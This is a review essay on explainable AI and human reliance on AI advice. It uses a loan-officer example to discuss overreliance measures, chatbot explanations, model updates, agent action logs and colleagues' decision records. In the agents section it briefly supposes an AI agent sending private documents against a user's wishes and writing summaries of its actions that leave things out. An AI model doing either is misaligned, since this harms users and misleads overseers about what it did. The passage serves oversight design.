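Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used Schemmer and colleagues' measure, and another ten used an older one that counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person would have been wrong anyway. In the loan example without explanations, the model was wrong about 20 loans and the officer ended up wrong about 16 of them, so overreliance is 80% by the older measure. Schemmer and colleagues' measure considers only the ten of those loans that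 she had first judged correctly. She switched to the model's wrong answer on six, so overreliance is 60%. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing two papers could mistake the gap for a difference between two AI systems.

Questionnaires about trust can't replace either measure. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw highlights followed correct advice more often but trusted the program about as much as the other group did (4.40 against 4.45 out of 7). The clinicians' higher trust is therefore weak evidence that they made better diagnoses.

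The standard procedure may affect the results. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, as the newer measures require. But a loan officer usually sees the score as soon as she opens the file. People who have already committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it, so these experiments could underestimate how often the same screen would mislead a loan officer at work.

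## What is unknown about conversations, long use and AI agents?

Most experiments on reliance last one sitting. The participant can't question the explanation, she leaves before she knows the system well, and the system only gives advice. At work, a loan officer might ask a chatbot about a refused loan, use the same model for years and hand some of her correspondence to an AI agent, a program that can browse websites, buy things and send messages by itself. Researchers know much less about these situations than about one-off decisions.

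### Building an explanation together

Miller found that people usually explain things in conversation. Some researchers have since made the stronger claim that the explainer and the listener build the understanding together. The explainer can't prepare a finished explanation, because at the start neither of them knows exactly what needs explaining.

Suppose a customer asks the loan officer why the bank turned her down, and the officer starts with the customer's debts. The customer looks puzzled and says that her sister owes just as much and got a loan. The officer sees that the customer is asking why the bank treated the sisters differently, so she talks about the new job instead.

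The researchers describe this as monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs that the other person has or hasn't understood. Scaffolding is temporary help, pitched slightly above what a learner can manage alone, which the teacher withdraws as the learner improves. The officer compares what the customer seems to understand with what she needs to understand, and chooses the next remark to narrow the gap. Both can change during the conversation, since a customer who first wanted a reason may later want to know how to appeal. This goes further than personalisation, in which a system decides beforehand that someone is a beginner and shows her the simple version.

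Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* (2026) announces a 30-chapter handbook, *Social Explainable AI*, that develops this view with contributions from linguistics, philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. Kary Främling, a computer scientist who put the book together with Katharina Rohlfing and Brian Lim, gives the example of a model that values a house at five million. The model should first mention the house's condition, size and location, then give more specific details when the user asks.

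Much of the evidence for the view comes from conversations between people. The psychologists Clark and Krych, for instance, found that pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. This finding may not carry over to machines. A loan officer who explains a refusal usually knows the bank's rules, while a chatbot may be fluent and attentive but wrong about the model it is explaining.

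### A chatbot that explains loan decisions

In the best test so far, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people, most with no background in machine learning, to judge ten loan applications before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. For one of these groups, it also discussed the reasons each person had given for their first answer. The last group could type any question to a chatbot built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

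| What people had besides the prediction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chatbot that discussed the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

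The people who could ask anything spent nearly three times as long as those with no explanations, and gave up correct answers far more often. Their self-reliance was significantly lower than even the dashboard group's. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and no group reached the 70% it would have scored by accepting every prediction. Each person's self-reliance score is rough because the model was wrong about only three of the ten applications, but the averages cover about 60 people per group and the drop is large.

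He and his colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. People who felt they understood the system also tended to rely on it too much, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

According to the abstract, chatbots gave people a better understanding of the system than the dashboard did, but the difference was not significant in the experiment's own test. A more objective measure compared the three features a person named as most important to her own decision with the features that mattered most to the model. The language-model group did significantly worse on this measure than everyone else who had explanations. However, it is a poor test of understanding, because an officer who knew exactly how the model worked but disagreed with it would get a low score.

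The experiment also doesn't really test the idea that people build explanations together. The scripted chatbots offered a menu of questions and the language model answered whatever people typed, but He and colleagues didn't design any of them to track what the user had understood. The version that discussed people's own reasons came closest, and it did no better than the plain script. The results are good evidence that easier access to explanations can make overreliance worse. It is still unknown whether a chatbot that monitors understanding would do better.

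A bank could test whether conversation helps loan officers understand its model by giving three groups of officers the same facts about it. The first group would read them on a page, and the second could put questions to a chatbot. The third group's chatbot would also ask questions, such as what the model would do if this customer had been in her job for five years, and use the officer's mistakes to choose what to explain next. Afterwards all the officers would predict the model's decisions on new applications without help, and then judge some cases in which its advice was wrong. The page should come with practice questions that take as long as the conversations, or the third group might do better only because it spent more time on the task.

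### Where to put the sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people less likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. But each participant saw one answer at a time. Sources accumulate over a longer conversation, and designers have to decide where to show them.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four ways of displaying a chatbot's sources. In the study, 372 people used a chatbot that searched the web to help them write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. The sources appeared in a list behind a button, on cards that popped up under the cursor, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported.

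In one study, people mostly skimmed the sources a chatbot cited. The chatbot showed about 26 citations per conversation, and people opened sources to read between one and five times on average, depending on the layout. They typically spent about 23 minutes on the whole study, but on average only 23 to 69 seconds reading sources. People probably open and read sources less in ordinary use, because everyone in the study had to cite at least four.

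The layout made no significant difference to trust. The sidebar seemed to improve the essays' critical thinking, as scored by a language model, but only when there were many citations. By He and Liu's estimates, the sidebar scored lower than the list when there were few citations, but the gap narrowed with each added citation and reversed at about 18. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from 14 to 24.) With only a few sources, a second column may distract more than it helps.

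All four layouts showed sources, so the comparison can't establish whether showing sources improved the essays. A writer can also weigh sources well and still repeat something false. A more direct experiment would plant errors in some of the chatbot's answers, link each error to a page that contradicts it, and count how many errors end up in the essays with each layout and with no sources.

### Using a system for months

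People who use a system for a long time form an idea of how it behaves, which researchers call a mental model. A loan officer might come to believe that the bank's system is reliable for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones. If she is right, she knows when to check its output, even if she never reads an explanation.

Some evidence suggests that people get to know a system as they use it. *Not Just Novelty* (2024) followed 12 people over ten sessions with an AI tool that helped them write in several steps. All but one came to feel familiar with the tool, and users reported that they could anticipate its outputs, though nobody tested their predictions. One participant found the output satisfying, "so I kinda stop exploring", which suggests that a person's understanding of a system may stop improving once the system is good enough.

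*Time2Stop* (Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a longer field experiment, did vary the explanations. It tested an app that predicts when someone is overusing their phone and interrupts with a reminder. The study ran for eight weeks, with reminders in the last four, and 71 young adults completed it. The app switched between versions from day to day, and one version explained each reminder by identifying the kind of behaviour that prompted it.

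People's accuracy ratings were 54% higher for reminders with explanations than for reminders without them. Orzikulova and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people recognise their overuse. But both versions used the same kind of model, retrained every night, so the explanations may simply have made the same predictions more convincing. People's app use gives some support to this reading, as they opened the apps they wanted to avoid about 8% less often than before with explanations and 10% less often without. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

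Neither study tested whether people's understanding of the system had become more accurate. No study found so far has tested this over weeks or months, which is a serious gap because people normally use a system at work for a long time.

It is also unclear how long people keep reading explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a single-session experiment, people spent much less time on an explanation when the AI agreed with their first answer, and many missed attention tests hidden in the text. Reading less when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. An explanation might reveal that the officer and the model have both misjudged a customer, but the officer has no reason to read it.

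An officer whose model nearly always agrees with her could stop reading its output within a few months. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which expert users gradually disengaged from AI decision support, and suggests that this was partly because of the mental effort involved.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to measure such changes. It splits the effect of a decision tool at time t into two parts:

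τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

Here δₜ is the immediate effect on a new user of the tool, Δₜ is the change that comes from getting used to it, and τₜ is the total. A bank could measure all three by dividing its officers into three groups for six months. The first group would never see explanations, the second would see them from the first day, and the third only in the sixth month.

Suppose that in the sixth month the first group rejects 40% of the model's wrong advice, the second 42% and the third 50%. The immediate effect is 50 − 40 = 10 points, and habituation reduces it by 8, leaving a total effect of 2. A laboratory experiment would find an effect of about 10 points, while the bank would get 2. Researchers could also use the same trial to record how often officers open the explanations, and ask them every month to predict the model's decisions on new applications.

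### When the model changes

Long experience with a system is useful only if the system stays the same, and developers often replace the model behind a product. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) says the company restored GPT-4o after users objected, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Some objections were practical. A user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business".

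These users knew that the model had changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice a change of model when nobody tells them about it. They asked 252 people to each make eight searches for matching faces in photographs from the American Civil War, and they switched the face-recognition model at random between an old and a new version. After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

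This is surprising because the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed both counts when people made the comparison. But each search usually involved a new photograph, so people may have thought the photograph caused the difference. A loan officer would have the same trouble telling a change in the model from a difference between customers.

Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification site to keep diaries for two weeks while they switched freely between the two models. The users formed conflicting theories about the models. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and another suspected that the new one read writing on the photographs. The users knew only which model was new, so the result suggests that two weeks of experience is a poor substitute for information about how the models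 work.

A more accurate model can make people's decisions worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update should stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. Suppose the officer accepts the model's advice on salaried applicants but ignores it for the self-employed, whom she checks herself. If the bank then installs a more accurate model and she keeps these habits, her decisions could get worse.

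| Right decisions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model, on 70 salaried applicants | 68 | 63 |
| Model, on 30 self-employed applicants | 12 | 25 |
| Officer, on the same 30 after checking | 27 | 27 |
| Model alone, out of 100 | 80 | 88 |
| Officer and model together, out of 100 | 95 | 90 |

The new model makes eight more correct decisions than the old one, but the officer ends up with five fewer because its new mistakes are in cases she has learned not to check.

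A notice might help, but it isn't clear what it should contain. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier studies found that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it worse, and that simply telling them about an update can help repair trust after a failure. But the officer in the example should trust the model's advice on salaried applicants less, so a notice that repaired her trust in the model as a whole could do harm.

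Even the bank may not know that the model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to AI models. Only two published a central list of which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of its model.

Researchers could add a model update to the six-month trial. Some officers would get no notice, some would learn only that the model had changed, and some would see examples of a few kinds of application on which it had become better or worse. Researchers would mainly compare how many of the model's new mistakes each group catches among salaried applicants.

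### Agents that act

An agent's mistake can have effects before its user knows about it. Suppose the refused customer asks an agent to find another lender and apply. Before it acts, she needs to see which lenders it has chosen, which of her documents it will send them, what it may spend and which steps she can't undo. An explanation of why the agent prefers one lender is also useful, but it matters less at this point than knowing that the agent is about to send her payslips to an unfamiliar broker.

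While the agent works, she needs a way to stop it and a warning if it departs from the plan, because she probably won't watch every step. Afterwards she needs a list of what it sent, to whom and when, and instructions for reversing whatever she can. The list should come from the software's own record of its actions, because a summary written by the model might leave things out, just as written reasoning often omits what influenced an answer. The lender's staff need to know that they are dealing with a program, which is partly a matter for the law.

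*Visible Reasoning* (October 2026), by Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, addresses one part of this, the reasons for an agent's recommendation. It proposes a log that ranks the tools an agent used, such as a news search or a database of share prices, by their apparent influence on the answer. Users can exclude a tool and run the agent again.

A separate program scores each tool without asking the model:

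score = 0.4a + 0.3b + 0.2c + 0.1d

Here a is how similar in meaning the tool's output is to the final answer, b is the output's average similarity to the model's reasoning steps, c is the share of those steps that the output clearly resembles, and d is higher when fewer steps lie between the tool and the answer. When there are no such steps, only a and d count, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In a demonstration about career advice, a student's social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 to the answer and no steps in between, so it scored 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74, the highest score of the five tools.

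The score measures resemblance, which isn't the same as influence. One terrible review might lead the customer's agent to reject a lender, yet never appear in the answer. Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't establish causes. To test the ranking, they reran the agent in three scenarios with invented data, once without the highest-ranked tool and once without the lowest-ranked one, and compared each new answer with the original. The similarity to the original was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top tool and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom one.

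This is the right kind of test, but it used only three scenarios, and a ranking that put the two tools in random order would pass all three one time in eight. The tests also didn't check the order of the tools in between. In a scenario about investing, all four scores were between 0.66 and 0.70, yet the log listed the top tool as "High" and the other three as "Medium".

The approval rating is much weaker evidence. After guided sessions with the log, 46 of 50 people gave a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranking had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. There was no comparison group, the question combined understanding with trust, and everyone was either a professional with experience building AI systems or a computing student. The rating suggests that such people like the log. It can't confirm that the ranking is faithful, which the removal tests examined. Neither result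 shows that users would notice when an agent had relied on a misleading source.

Running the agent again also works only because the demonstrations ended in advice. The customer can ask for a new recommendation repeatedly, but she can't take back an application that has reached a lender. For agents that act, the most important question is when to interrupt the user. If an agent asks for approval at every step, she may soon approve everything without reading, and if it never asks, she finds out what it did too late to stop it.

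An experiment could give people an agent with a test mailbox and a small budget for a month of errands. During a few errands, the agent would try to do something the user had said they didn't want, such as sending private documents to a stranger. One group would approve every step, one would approve only the steps they couldn't undo, and one would get a record of the agent's actions afterwards. Researchers would count how many unwanted actions each group prevented or corrected, measure how much time each group spent, and check whether people still read the approval requests in the fourth week.

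### How much is too much, and for whom?

More information can make things worse. In the diary study of face recognition, one user said of the old model's long lists that "after scrolling through the first 50, you kinda give up". Another enjoyed the search and preferred the longer lists, so no single amount suited everyone, even among ten people with the same hobby.

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach developed two questionnaires in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, one measuring how much transparency people want from a technology and the other how much they think they get. If a smart oven switches itself off, for example, its owner may want to know whether it detected a fire risk or a sensor failed. Comparing the two scores can show a designer whether to add or remove information. But as Hein and colleagues point out, people who misunderstand a system may not feel that anything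 is missing, so the questionnaires can't replace a test of their understanding.

People mostly want explanations when something surprises them. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 regular Facebook users. They wanted short, non-technical explanations, mainly for unfamiliar content, and some control over how much they saw. Most had never had such explanations and were imagining what they would like, but their answers fit the experiment in which people read more when the AI disagreed with them. A system that gave explanations only when users were surprised would be pleasant to use, but it would not explain mistakes that look normal.

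Expertise also affects how people judge explanations. All 25 professionals approved of the log of an agent's tools, but four of the 25 students did not, because they had trouble with the breakdown of the scores. Explanations can also seem unnecessary to people who already know the subject well. One person in the phone study dismissed the explanations for this reason ("I was aware of my phone overuse"), and others found them too general to be useful. Of the 71 participants, 45% ranked the version with explanations first, but 19% ranked it third, while 8% ranked the same version without explanations third.

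Designers usually compromise by showing a short explanation and putting the rest behind a button. This may work better than they fear. In He and Liu's experiment, people whose sources were hidden behind a button opened them more often than the other groups and spent the most time reading them, perhaps because people who choose to open a list are more inclined to read it. But this group's essays did not improve as the number of sources grew.

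The right amount of explanation also depends on how much time people have and how much a mistake would harm them. A loan officer with forty files to review may spend thirty seconds on an explanation, while a customer who was refused a loan might willingly spend an evening on a full page about the decision. When people use an AI agent, their needs also change from one action to the next. One line is enough for a café booking, but before the agent sends the customer's payslips to a lender, she should see exactly which files it will send and to whom, even if that takes a whole screen.

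## What can users learn from how colleagues used the same system?

A loan officer who doubts the model's score can ask a colleague what he did with a similar one. The colleague may know something about the customer's employer that never reached the model, or remember how an earlier exception turned out. A written record of colleagues' decisions could put this knowledge on the loan officer's screen. It isn't yet clear whether such a record improves decisions. The study that introduced the idea collected opinions about a mock-up, and two companies that later built a working version measured how many employees used their AI systems, not how well those employees decided.

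### A price and three colleagues

*Expanding Explainability*, by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, begins with a seller at a cloud software company who asks an AI tool what to charge a large financial institution. The tool recommends a price and explains the recommendation. The explanation looks sound, so the seller submits the bid, but the client chooses a competitor. The model may have worked as intended. But it lacked information that other sellers might have had, such as that the client's budget was tight.

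The researchers ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies to find out what the seller should have seen. The participants wanted to know who had done what with the AI's advice, when, and why. These four details became the 4W record.

The researchers then drew a screen for an imaginary sale and showed it, one piece at a time, to 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, mostly in sales, cybersecurity and health care. Each participant played a salesperson offering software to a client called Scout Inc. The AI recommended a price of $100 and listed the factors behind it, such as costs and sales quotas. Participants named their own price and rated their confidence in it. Next they saw how many colleagues had received the same recommendation and how many had sold at that price, followed by entries from three of those colleagues. Each entry showed the colleague's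 name, picture and job title, the date, whether they had accepted the AI's price, whether the sale had gone through, and a short comment. One entry was from a director, Jess, who had priced below cost to keep a customer.

After reading the entries, 26 of the 29 people lowered their price, and the average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

These figures can't show that $73.80 was a better price, because Scout Inc. is fictional and nobody knows what it would have paid. The researchers also wrote the three entries themselves, and there was no comparison group. Participants' prices moved much closer together (the standard deviation fell from $57.20 to $15.80), but this could have happened because they all learned something useful or because they all followed the director. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues say that they did not design the study to measure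 effects, and call its insights "formative instead of evaluative". *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), which restates the idea, is less careful when it says that social context "can help people make better, more actionable decisions". The interviews are good evidence that people felt better informed, but they provide no evidence about whether their decisions improved.

### What the record makes visible

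Ehsan, Liao and colleagues sort the participants' reactions into three kinds of context. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

| Context | What the record shows | In the loan example | What participants hoped to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | The AI's past advice and what people did with it | Colleagues overrode four of the last ten refusals of people who had just changed jobs | A better sense of when to trust the AI |
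| Decision | The circumstances of similar cases | One of the four was a nurse who had moved to a better-paid post, and she repaid | Facts the model lacks, and support for disagreeing with it |
| Organisational | What the organisation accepts, and who knows what | A branch manager approved the nurse's loan and can explain why | A feel for unwritten rules, a person to ask, and a trail for audits |

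The decision context is probably the most valuable. Participants talked about "crew knowledge", the informal knowledge people pick up on the job and from each other. A seller said that no machine could be expected to know about clients' allegiances or the internal projects that affect their budgets. The bank's officer has the same problem with the nurse, since she can't learn from the model's score whether people who move for better pay tend to repay. She could get a rough answer in a minute or two from a dozen earlier cases and their outcomes.

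Past overrides also show people what they are allowed to do. Several participants took Jess's discount as permission to offer one too, and a security analyst said the comments revealed "what I can also get away with". No analysis of the model would uncover this information about the organisation. Another analyst said "people are black boxes too", so he or she thought it odd to demand explanations only from the machine.

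Many participants ended up trusting the AI less and themselves more. That may have been the right response to the mock-up, but outcomes in a real record can mislead. If a seller offers $70 and the client accepts, the record shows a success, although the client might have paid $100. Discounts will therefore nearly always look wise. The bank has the opposite problem, because when an officer follows the model and refuses a good customer, the record doesn't show the mistake.

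On average, participants ranked "what happened" as the most important of the four parts of the record (1.90), just ahead of "why" (1.97) and well ahead of "who" (3.03) and "when" (3.10). The low rank of "who" helps designers, because names cause most of the privacy problems.

### Two companies that tried it

*Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes two companies that put 4W records into use. It builds on the computer scientist Mark Ackerman's argument, made in 2000, that there is always a gap between what people need from a system socially and what the technology can support. People's needs change with circumstances, while software is rigid. The gap never closes completely, so the aim is to map it and find where a partial fix would help most.

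Their framework divides the map into six blocks, three technical (data, model and explanations) and three social (trust, actionability and values). Someone using it at the bank would ask how old the loan data are, what the model's supplier refuses to disclose and what kind of explanation the screen shows. They would also ask whether officers trust the model too much or too little, whether an officer can act on the explanation, and whether the bank makes overrides so tedious that nobody attempts them. Investigators often have to return to an earlier block because of what they learn. A bank might start by examining why officers ignore the model and end up renegotiating its supplier's contract. Gambetti and colleagues apply the same idea to medical systems and warn that adding explanations won't always narrow the gap.

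The first company, called SalesCorp in the study, had spent $5 million on a pricing tool called Kuro. It was 90% accurate and displayed its confidence and the three most important factors behind each price, yet only 10% of sellers used it. Junior sellers saw it as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree, so they avoided it. Senior sellers thought they knew better than the tool. Overriding a price meant audits and escalations, and many sellers walked over to ask a colleague instead.

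The researchers asked sellers to record in a shared spreadsheet how they had handled any borderline recommendation and to give a tweet-length reason. The sheet had over 400 entries within a week, and use of Kuro rose to 42%. After the company built the record into the tool, use reached 87%.

The second company, SecureCorp, had a $10 million tool called Atlas that advised analysts on which firewall ports to close. Atlas was 92% accurate, but only 2% of the workforce used it. The analysts all knew that the company had fired a colleague, Julie, after she followed a mistaken recommendation from Atlas. SecureCorp added a 4W record, and within a month 93% were using Atlas.

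These increases are striking, but it's hard to tell what caused them. SecureCorp also renegotiated liability with the supplier, changed its training and ran an educational campaign, any of which might have reassured people who were afraid of losing their jobs. Neither company had a comparison group. Use could also have risen without any improvement in judgement, because a screen full of colleagues' entries shows people that everyone else is using the tool. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites research in which seeing other people use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

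The 400 entries are more persuasive. Participants in the earlier interviews had doubted that busy people would write entries that mainly benefit others, but people at SalesCorp did so even though they had to leave their usual software. It is unclear whether they would keep doing it for a year.

The spreadsheet also illustrates how such records can make an AI seem less accurate than it is. Suppose Kuro makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right. If sellers write about 80 of the 100 wrong ones but only 90 of the 900 right ones, 47% of the 170 entries will describe mistakes, even though only 10% of the recommendations were wrong.

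### When three opinions are really one

The main danger of a 4W record is that colleagues copy each other. Suppose a price recommended by the AI is as likely to be wrong as right, and each colleague judges such prices correctly 70% of the time. If one colleague rejects the price, the chance that it is wrong rises from 50% to 70%. If three colleagues reject it independently, the chance is

P(wrong) = (0.5 × 0.7³) / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%

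Now suppose only the first colleague examined the price and the other two copied him. The two copied entries add no evidence, so the chance is still 70%. The seller who opens the record sees three rejections in both cases.

If she starts out thinking the other two were equally likely to have copied or judged independently, the correct figure is 76%, lower than the midpoint of about 82% between 70% and 93%. The agreement makes copying more likely, because three copied entries always match and three independent ones often don't.

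Copying colleagues can also be reasonable. After two independent rejections, the chance that the price is wrong is 84%. If a third colleague then judges the price to be right, that chance falls only to 70%, so he should still reject it. Everyone after him is in the same position, so thirty rejections would be no better evidence than the first two. Economists call this an information cascade. When the price is actually right, the first two colleagues will both wrongly reject it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and everyone after them will then have a sensible reason to repeat the mistake.

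Readers probably wouldn't notice if several colleagues' comments rested on the same source. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion that rested on a single source as in one that independent sources had reached separately. SalesCorp's sellers began adding "+1" to comments they found useful, much as people do on social media, and these votes could make the problem worse. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports that manipulated positive ratings on a social news site made further positive ratings 32% more likely, while users tended to correct manipulated negative ones. A wrong comment that gets an early vote may therefore keep attracting more. In *Use of a controlled experiment and computational models* (2019), people who saw a burst of peers' choices early on moved away from the best option and towards what the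 peers had chosen.

A bank could reduce copying by asking each officer for her own judgement before she sees the record, and by marking entries whose writers had already read the others. It could also ask for reasons in the writer's own words, since three people who each examined a file will usually mention different details. But organisations have good reasons to standardise. SecureCorp's analysts chose a fixed template for the "why", which makes entries easier to read but harder to tell apart.

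Some data scientists in the 2021 interviews wanted to train the AI on colleagues' comments. The comments could supply facts the model lacks, but the model would also learn to reproduce any mistake that colleagues had copied. The next user would then see that the model's output matched the record and take that as confirmation.

### Experiments with a second opinion

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports controlled experiments that come fairly close to testing a 4W record. In the first, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a program that was right about 15 of them. Some also saw another worker's verdict on each review. These people became warier of the program in general. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

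A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model. In two of its four versions, the second opinion made people significantly less accurate. In a third experiment, 336 people could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted less of the wrong advice and did not reject more of the right advice, but only when the peers agreed with the program fairly often. This modestly supports an idea from the 2021 interviews, that the record should appear only when someone asks for it.

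The tests were rather unfavourable to second opinions. Participants saw a verdict with no reason or outcome, so the experiments tested only part of what a 4W record contains. Some of the peers were also poor judges. The group that disagreed most with the program matched it on about 30% of the reviews, so its members could have been right about 55% of them at best. The median participant in the first experiment finished the whole task in 176 seconds, or under nine seconds for each review of 280 to 300 words. Most participants can't have read the reviews properly, so they would have had little basis for choosing between two verdicts. An officer who has studied the customer's file might choose better.

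More detail about an adviser doesn't always help. In *The Perverse Effects of Social Transparency on Online Advice Taking* (2015), people who could see a financial adviser's web history were more likely to follow mediocre advice, and earned less as a result. The effect was stronger when the history suggested the adviser had concentrated on the task. An officer might be similarly impressed by a long, conscientious note from a colleague who had reached the wrong conclusion.

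### Names, blame and the power to edit

A record of how staff use an AI can also be used to monitor them. One security analyst in the 2021 interviews liked being able to trace decisions after an attack, but warned that in a company that likes to monitor people, "you are out of luck". A bank manager could easily use the record to rank officers by how often they override the model. Officers who expected this might stop overriding it, or write only reasons that nobody could criticise, and the record would lose the candid remarks that made it useful.

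Most salespeople in the interviews were happy to show everything, while many people from health care and government had reservations. SecureCorp's analysts voted to leave names out and show years of experience instead. This protects people, but it removes one of the record's main benefits, which is that readers can contact the writer. The software could forward questions to the writer without revealing the name, although in a team of five everyone would guess who it was.

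Fear of blame may lead users to follow colleagues' past decisions even when the record contains nothing new about the case. One analyst explained that if a colleague had done the same thing with the AI's advice, "it distributes the risk". This is understandable after what happened to Julie, but an officer who follows a bad precedent may then be safer from blame than one who departs from it for a good reason. *Would I regret being different?* found that choosing AI increased people's regret, but less so when using AI was the norm. People seem to find a mistake easier to bear when others might have made it too. Researchers would need to separate this comfort from any improvement in judgement.

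Someone also has to decide who may edit the entries. Participants wanted quality control and worried about confidential details. A loan officer's note could easily mention a customer's illness or divorce. But auditors need to know that nobody rewrote a reason after the loan went bad, and a manager who can delete a medical detail could also delete an embarrassing override. The bank could keep the originals in a restricted log and show staff an edited version with the changes marked. It should also label each entry with the model version it refers to. Whether anyone outside the bank should see the log is a question of public accountability.

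### What a trial would compare

A controlled trial would have to separate the facts in a record from the social pressure that comes with them. The bank could first ask some officers to independently judge old loans with known outcomes and write down their reasons, so that the researchers know which entries are genuine second opinions. Five groups of other officers would then judge the same loans, and every group would see the model's score and its usual explanation.

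| Group | What officers also see | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The starting point |
| 2 | Facts from colleagues' notes, without names or decisions | Whether the extra facts help (against group 1) |
| 3 | Colleagues' decisions, without reasons | Whether people simply follow others (against group 1) |
| 4 | The full record from the start | Whether seeing colleagues adds anything to the facts (against group 2) |
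| 5 | The full record, but only after giving their own answer | Whether committing first reduces copying (against group 4) |

If group 2 did as well as group 4, the bank could collect useful facts about customers without recording who did what, which would avoid most of the problems with surveillance. The researchers should report results separately for loans where the model was wrong, where the colleagues were wrong and where both were. For some loans, they could also replace two of the independent entries with copies of the first and tell only half the officers about the copies. These officers should give the three entries less weight than the others do.

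The trial would need about 2,800 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 78% to 81% in the share of correct decisions, at the usual 5% significance level. If each officer decided 100 files, that would take 28 officers per group, or 140 across the five groups. In practice the trial would need more, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

An experiment with old files can't answer the questions about surveillance, blame and editing, because officers don't risk their jobs when they judge loans that ended years ago. To answer them, the bank would have to give the record to only some branches for several months, and vary whether entries carry names and whether managers can read them. It could then count how many entries officers write, how often they override the model, and how many of their reasons a colleague finds useful. At the end, it could interview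 officers anonymously about what they had left out.

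## What would make AI transparent to regulators and the public?

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the bank for a loan. The bank refuses 400 people in group A and 200 in group B, so it approves 60% of group A and 80% of group B. Every refused applicant gets a letter with the true reasons for their low score. No applicant could find the gap in approval rates from their own letter. Even someone who read all 600 letters couldn't tell whether the bank had been harder on group A or had received more applications from it. The gap appears only in the records of all 2,000 applicants, including those the bank approved.

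Groups this large would almost never differ by 20 points by chance. But the model may still apply the same rule to everyone, as in this breakdown.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New to their job: applied | 600 | 200 |
| New to their job: refused | 360 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Longer in their job: applied | 400 | 800 |
| Longer in their job: refused | 40 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| All refusals | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |

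People with the same job tenure have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. Group A's overall chance is lower only because three times as many of its members started a job recently, perhaps because many are women who returned to work after having children.

To judge whether this is fair, a regulator would want to know who repaid. Suppose that, among the approved applicants who were new to their jobs, 12 of the 240 in group A and 12 of the 80 in group B later defaulted. The default rates are 5% and 15%, so the model is treating two very different risks as the same, and the bank is probably refusing good customers in group A. (The figures aren't conclusive, because the approved applicants in the two groups may differ in other ways.)

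### Who can act on a disclosure

Organisations can disclose information about an AI system in five main ways, which reach people with very different powers.

| Instrument | Who gets the information | What they can do with it | What they would learn about groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | Users and customers | Ask questions, or ask for a person | Nothing |
| Explanation of a decision | The affected person | Correct a mistake, complain or go to court | The reasons for one refusal |
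| Documentation | The regulator, and the bank if it bought the model | Check the system and, for the regulator, order changes | The gap, if somebody tested for it |
| Public register | Journalists, researchers and campaigners | Find out who uses which system and start asking questions | Only that a scoring system exists |
| Outside audit | Whoever commissioned it, and sometimes the public | Test the system independently | The gap, if the auditor can see the records |

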